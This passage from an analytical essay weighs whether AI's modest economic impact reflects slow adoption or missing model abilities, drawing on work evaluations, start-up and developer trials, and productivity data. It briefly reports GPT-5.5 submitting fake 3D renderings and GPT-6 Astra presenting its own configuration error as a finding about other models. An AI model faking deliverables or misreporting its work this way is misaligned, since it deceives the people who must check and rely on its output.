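The centre tried replacing the index's human reviewers with AI ones, which overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model file and inspecting the geometry. A firm that gives such work to AI therefore still has to pay a skilled person to check it.

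Epoch AI has run a similar test on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Staff would have rejected or revised every output.

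Some of the failures bear directly on Amodei's reply to Patel. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style in its context and still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as a finding about those models' abilities, even though it had the evidence of its mistake. More text would probably not have prevented either failure. But an employee also gets corrections, and the test allowed none, so it can't show how much a week of feedback would have helped the models.

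Models are gaining some abilities they recently lacked. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job with AI, and it failed at all the tasks. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks in November, and none met the standard for employees. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but Epoch's staff know AI well and have good reason to use it, so management's reluctance to change probably doesn't explain the result.

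### Better deployment or a new ability?

How much of this shortfall is overhang depends on what counts as the model. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that much future progress would come from "unhobbling", the removal of limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Summarising the idea for Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel said that early chatbots had to answer without reasoning first, had only the context that fitted in a short prompt, and had not been trained to use an office's email or messaging software. If the underlying model is already capable, on this view, removing such limits should be easier than creating new intelligence.

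Besiroglu replied that people could have said the same about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, yet nobody could have turned it into an office worker by training it on text. Patel pointed out that turning a language model into a chatbot, or teaching it to reason, had taken only about 1% more computing power. Besiroglu thought this looked like a small step only in hindsight. In 2015 a reasoning model would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training text, and ways of running the model fast enough to be useful, each of which took years.

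Newer models have gained some of the abilities that Erdil and Besiroglu said were missing. In April 2025 Erdil said that AI systems could not even book a flight properly, though he expected them to manage it by the end of the year. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In software, models no longer lack long-term coherence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models completing very large software-engineering jobs when the results are easy to check. Its author, who works on AI safety, nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%.

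Besiroglu had also said he would change his mind substantially if a model finished an arbitrary new video game that nobody had discussed online. Models have partly met this condition. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 35% of its games at the hardest level of Slay the Spire 2, which came out this year, against about 95% for the best human players. But the game is a sequel to a well-known one, which Besiroglu's wording rules out. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is closer to what he had in mind, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes one of the test's organisers as saying that the model beat the human benchmark for efficiency on 96% of levels. These results undercut the claim that models can't learn in a new setting, but they are weaker evidence about what a model retains a month later, or about settings where performance isn't scored.

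The abilities arrived sooner than Besiroglu expected, but in the way he predicted. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research and heavy investment in training, so work that only Astra can do was never part of the older models' overhang.

Tools, memory and scaffolding (the software around a model) are harder to classify because they leave the model unchanged. For example, Fable 5 raised the record on the Remote Labor Index from 4.17% to 16.1%, but its scaffolding included a second agent that played a demanding client. This agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was also larger, at $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models. The gain therefore reflects better scaffolding and more spending as well as a better model.

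Running last year's model in this year's scaffolding could separate the gains due to the model from those due to the scaffolding. If the old model scored 8%, then it could have achieved close to half of the new model's successes all along, given the right software. Whether that counts as an overhang depends partly on the definition. It seems sensible to include scaffolding that a competent firm could buy or build today, since capability means what a model can do with reasonable tools, and to exclude scaffolding not yet invented. Mollick's estimate of the overhang will be much larger than Patel's if Mollick includes every tool that people might devise in ten years and Patel includes only what he can set up in an afternoon.

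The same applies to continual learning. Patel's 100 hours are evidence of poor tools if a file of saved corrections would make a model a good podcast editor, and of a missing ability if only changing the model itself would do so.

### What revenue can and can't show

Some observers try to avoid these problems by looking at what customers pay. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated that Americans in jobs they can do from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year. The US accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion, then lowered this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere are suited to remote work. The AI industry's revenue was then probably in the low tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion, it was about a thousandth of those workers' earnings.

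Patel later put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below the wages of knowledge workers, which is too pessimistic. A ten-thousandth of Erdil's $20 trillion total for remote wages is $2 billion, far less than he had estimated for the industry's revenue several months earlier. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. If revenue grew to $200 billion a year, it would equal 1% of remote wages. Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not change his view much but that $500 billion would. The larger figure is 2.5% of Erdil's total.

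Erdil also divided revenue by computing power. The industry was using the equivalent of a few million H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and earned roughly $10,000 per chip per year, close to world output per person. This figure had stayed about the same since ChatGPT came out in 2022, although the models had improved enormously. Erdil concluded that AI systems were not orders of magnitude more productive than the typical worker. The figure will rise only if revenue grows faster than the number of chips.

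But competition could also explain flat revenue per chip. Suppose a model reviews a contract using $4 of computing, and the client would otherwise pay a lawyer $300. An AI company with no rivals might charge $100. With three rivals selling similar models, the price would fall towards $4, and the client would keep nearly all the benefit. Revenue then follows the cost of running the chips, however useful the work is. Prices do fall as models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than the less capable Fable 5.1. Cheaper models can also bring in new customers, since Kan and colleagues say that many tasks still can't justify Fable 5.2's price.

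Even if prices matched value exactly, Patel could not tell from low revenue alone whether firms had ignored a capable model or tried a model and found it inadequate, because they pay nothing in either case. To infer missing abilities, he also needs his hiring argument, which is much weaker for parts of jobs than for whole jobs.

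## What experiments and company results show

If slow adoption is the main limit, firms using the same models should get very different results, and training or reorganisation should produce large gains without a better model. If the main limit is what models can do, even willing and skilled users should gain little until a better model arrives, and then their results should jump. Both could be partly true, since a firm might gain from reorganising one year and from a new model the next. The most useful studies therefore hold either the models or the organisation fixed.

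### Start-ups with the same models

In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026) came closest to testing directly for an overhang. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard explains in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* that every firm received access to leading models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

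The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also sought 39.5% less outside capital, but their demand for labour did not change. One start-up automated its classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff, and its revenue rose from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

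This is good evidence of an overhang. The other firms had the same models and enough interest in AI to join the programme, yet they missed profitable uses that a few case studies helped their peers find. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post written with AI assistance, adds that founders with technical backgrounds gained no more than the rest, which suggests the obstacle was not a lack of technical skill.

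The revenue figure may not reflect what happened at a typical firm, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. If 100 firms would normally earn $1,000 each, and the case studies raised ten of them to $10,000 but did nothing for the other 90, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high. According to the blog post, the data also came from founders' weekly reports and did not measure the quality of the work. One firm had an AI agent draft plans for clinical trials, apparently without an expert to check them.

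Start-ups also have few old procedures to replace, so an insurer with 20,000 employees could not expect the same result in ten weeks. And some of the gain may come from selling AI rather than working with it. A separate study, *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026), found that building AI into the product is a primary way for start-ups to grow without large teams.

### Experienced programmers, a year apart

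METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, has tested whether AI speeds up experienced programmers on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Fortune, the 16 developers had expected AI to make them faster, so unwillingness to use it doesn't explain the slowdown, which the capability explanation predicts.

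METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers who were enthusiastic about AI increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

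The change from slower to probably faster fits the prediction that results improve when better models arrive. But the ten returning developers had also had months of practice, and the trial can't separate the two effects. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an average speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so they had some idea of where it would help. Gains also varied widely between developers, and the largest individual speedup was 25%.

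People's own estimates are far higher. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the first trial, which measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, so both results could be right. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Reports of time saved deserve similar caution.

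### Learning or better models?

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer proposes and the team accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer merged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

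Little changed when the order came out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues put the gain at 1.46 times by April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave smaller average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

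If developers improved because they learned to use the tools, firms that have not yet spent those months learning have an overhang. But if better models caused the improvement, the extra output was not available earlier. He and colleagues could not isolate the effect of new models. A made-up release date in August 2025 showed as large an effect as the real ones. They found that people who had used AI more produced more than colleagues in the same month. This suggests learning, but productive developers also tend to use AI more.

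*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has better evidence on timing. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compares each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Among developers who started using Anthropic's Claude Code soon after its release, the effect on output levelled off for months, then rose sharply when a new model, Opus 4.5, came out. Early users of an autocomplete tool whose model did not change had no such rise. The comparison isn't perfect, because autocomplete leaves less to learn, but such an abrupt rise seems more likely to come from a better model than from gradual practice.

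He and colleagues also found that AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The company, management and tools were the same for both. The models may work poorly on old code, or nobody may have written down how that code works. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the cause.

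The gains were expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company did not limit this spending. A firm that limits it might get much less from the same models without making any mistake.

### From code to finished software

AI tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of finished software they release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the full set of AI tools raises developers' commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects they work on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. For agents that work alongside a developer, the estimated increases are 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests, and 20% in releases.

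Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. They fitted a simple model to the data on autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If one stage's output grows by a factor A while people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code (A = 2) gives G ≈ 1.43, or 43% more output at the next stage. Putting 1.43 back into the formula gives 25% more at the stage after that, and repeating the step gives 17% more at the following one. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It also underpredicts what agents achieve in the middle stages, because agents help with those stages directly, so better tools can move the bottleneck closer to the finished product.

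At the company that He and colleagues studied, the bottleneck was code review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company responded mostly by letting AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

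This suggests that much of the company's human review was an unnecessary habit. But a count of reversals misses defects that surface slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between developers who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and others who want people accountable at every step. StrongDM, the security company that bans human review, is at one extreme.

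How much review a firm needs also depends on how reliable the model is, so a queue of unreviewed code can result from slow management, an unreliable model, or both. Review time isn't enough to identify the cause, but a trial that removed review from randomly chosen changes and tracked defects for a year would help to do so.

Weak demand may explain the last part of the loss. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use in the first three months after launch has not risen in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or users may take time to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, even good ones. The overhang includes only useful work, so if nobody wants the extra software, a model's unused ability to write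 it is not part of the overhang.

The 30% figure may also understate the gain, because a release can contain more improvements than before. And the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where much more code could go toward meeting a long list of unmet requests.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Company results outside programming are much less well documented. The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops technology for AI agents. Fortune (2025) made the figure famous with a story that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

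The report instead found that 60% of the organisations in its sample had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) points out that a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. Goedecke, another critic, divides the 5% by the 60% that evaluated such tools and gets a success rate of 8.3%.

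A pilot counted as a success if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, a phrase the report does not define further. Wiblin says the effect also had to appear within six months, so a project that broke even in that time counted as a failure. The 5% did not include general chatbots, and about 83% of general chatbot pilots led to implementation.

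The sample was small. PPC Land, a marketing news site, says the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed over 300 public AI projects, but Fortune reported 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. Wiblin thinks the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations. If three of about ten pilots succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 7% to 65%, which is too wide to support either optimism or pessimism.

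MIT NANDA attributes the failures to a "learning gap", meaning that most tools do not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time. The report says model quality is not the main barrier, but the ability to learn from feedback is exactly the capability that Patel says is missing. Wiblin also notes that all four authors develop or sell the agent technology the report recommends. Their diagnosis may still be right, but it needs support from people with less at stake.

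One lawyer's experience in the report fits both explanations. Her firm spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT, even though the vendor said its tool used the same underlying model. The firm had bought a bad product built on a capable model. But she would not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

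Writers have since used the 95% figure to support broader theories. In *The Deployment Wall*, Costa (2026) cites it, along with Fortune's sample sizes, to argue that deployment, not intelligence, is the barrier. Costa works for HCLTech, which sells technology services to large companies. He describes six stages that a project must pass and shows that moderate losses at each would leave few projects. The arithmetic is right, since losing 40% at each of six stages leaves 4.7%. But the same arithmetic would hold if most projects dropped out because the model made too many errors, and Costa says his rates for each stage are illustrative.

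The study by He and colleagues is a much better guide to what a company can achieve. They used usage logs and 28 months of output instead of executives' impressions, and they compared each developer with colleagues. The company they studied had unusually favourable conditions, so they treat its gains as an upper bound. Even there, the target took ten months to reach, so it would have been too early to judge the results after six.

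Some broader research also supports the organisational explanation. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces firms' productivity gains from AI to durable, firm-specific knowledge that workers build up on the job. If this is right, a firm can't get the whole gain just by buying the model. Consultancy surveys add little. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents say that AI has improved their own productivity, but METR's first trial showed how wrong such judgements can be. Respondents also overpredicted job cuts, as the share who expected AI-related cuts at their organisation a year earlier was about double the share who now report any.

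### Pay, hours and national productivity

If AI were already doing much of people's work, the effects should eventually appear in national records. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official data on their pay and hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, showed that many employers encouraged workers to use chatbots and offered training, which increased use. But users reported saving only about 3% of their time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

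Workers saved little time even when their employers encouraged them to use chatbots, which fits the capability explanation, at least for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. The study does not cover today's agents. Pay and hours are also indirect measures, because a worker who finishes early may do more for the same salary or take a longer break.

American productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown faster, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. He thought the rising part of the curve had begun. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued the same month that AI's effects did not yet appear in data on jobs, productivity or inflation.

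Workers' estimates suggest that AI explains only part of the acceleration. At the start of 2026, American workers reported time savings equal to 2.3% of all working time, built up over the three years since ChatGPT came out. If they had turned all of that time into extra output, it would have added less than 0.8 percentage points a year on average, compared with an acceleration of 1.3 points. AI's contribution in 2025 could be larger than this if the savings were concentrated in that year or if workers' estimates missed gains from reorganised processes. But output per hour also rises when firms stop hiring while their sales keep growing, so one good year can't settle whether Brynjolfsson is right.
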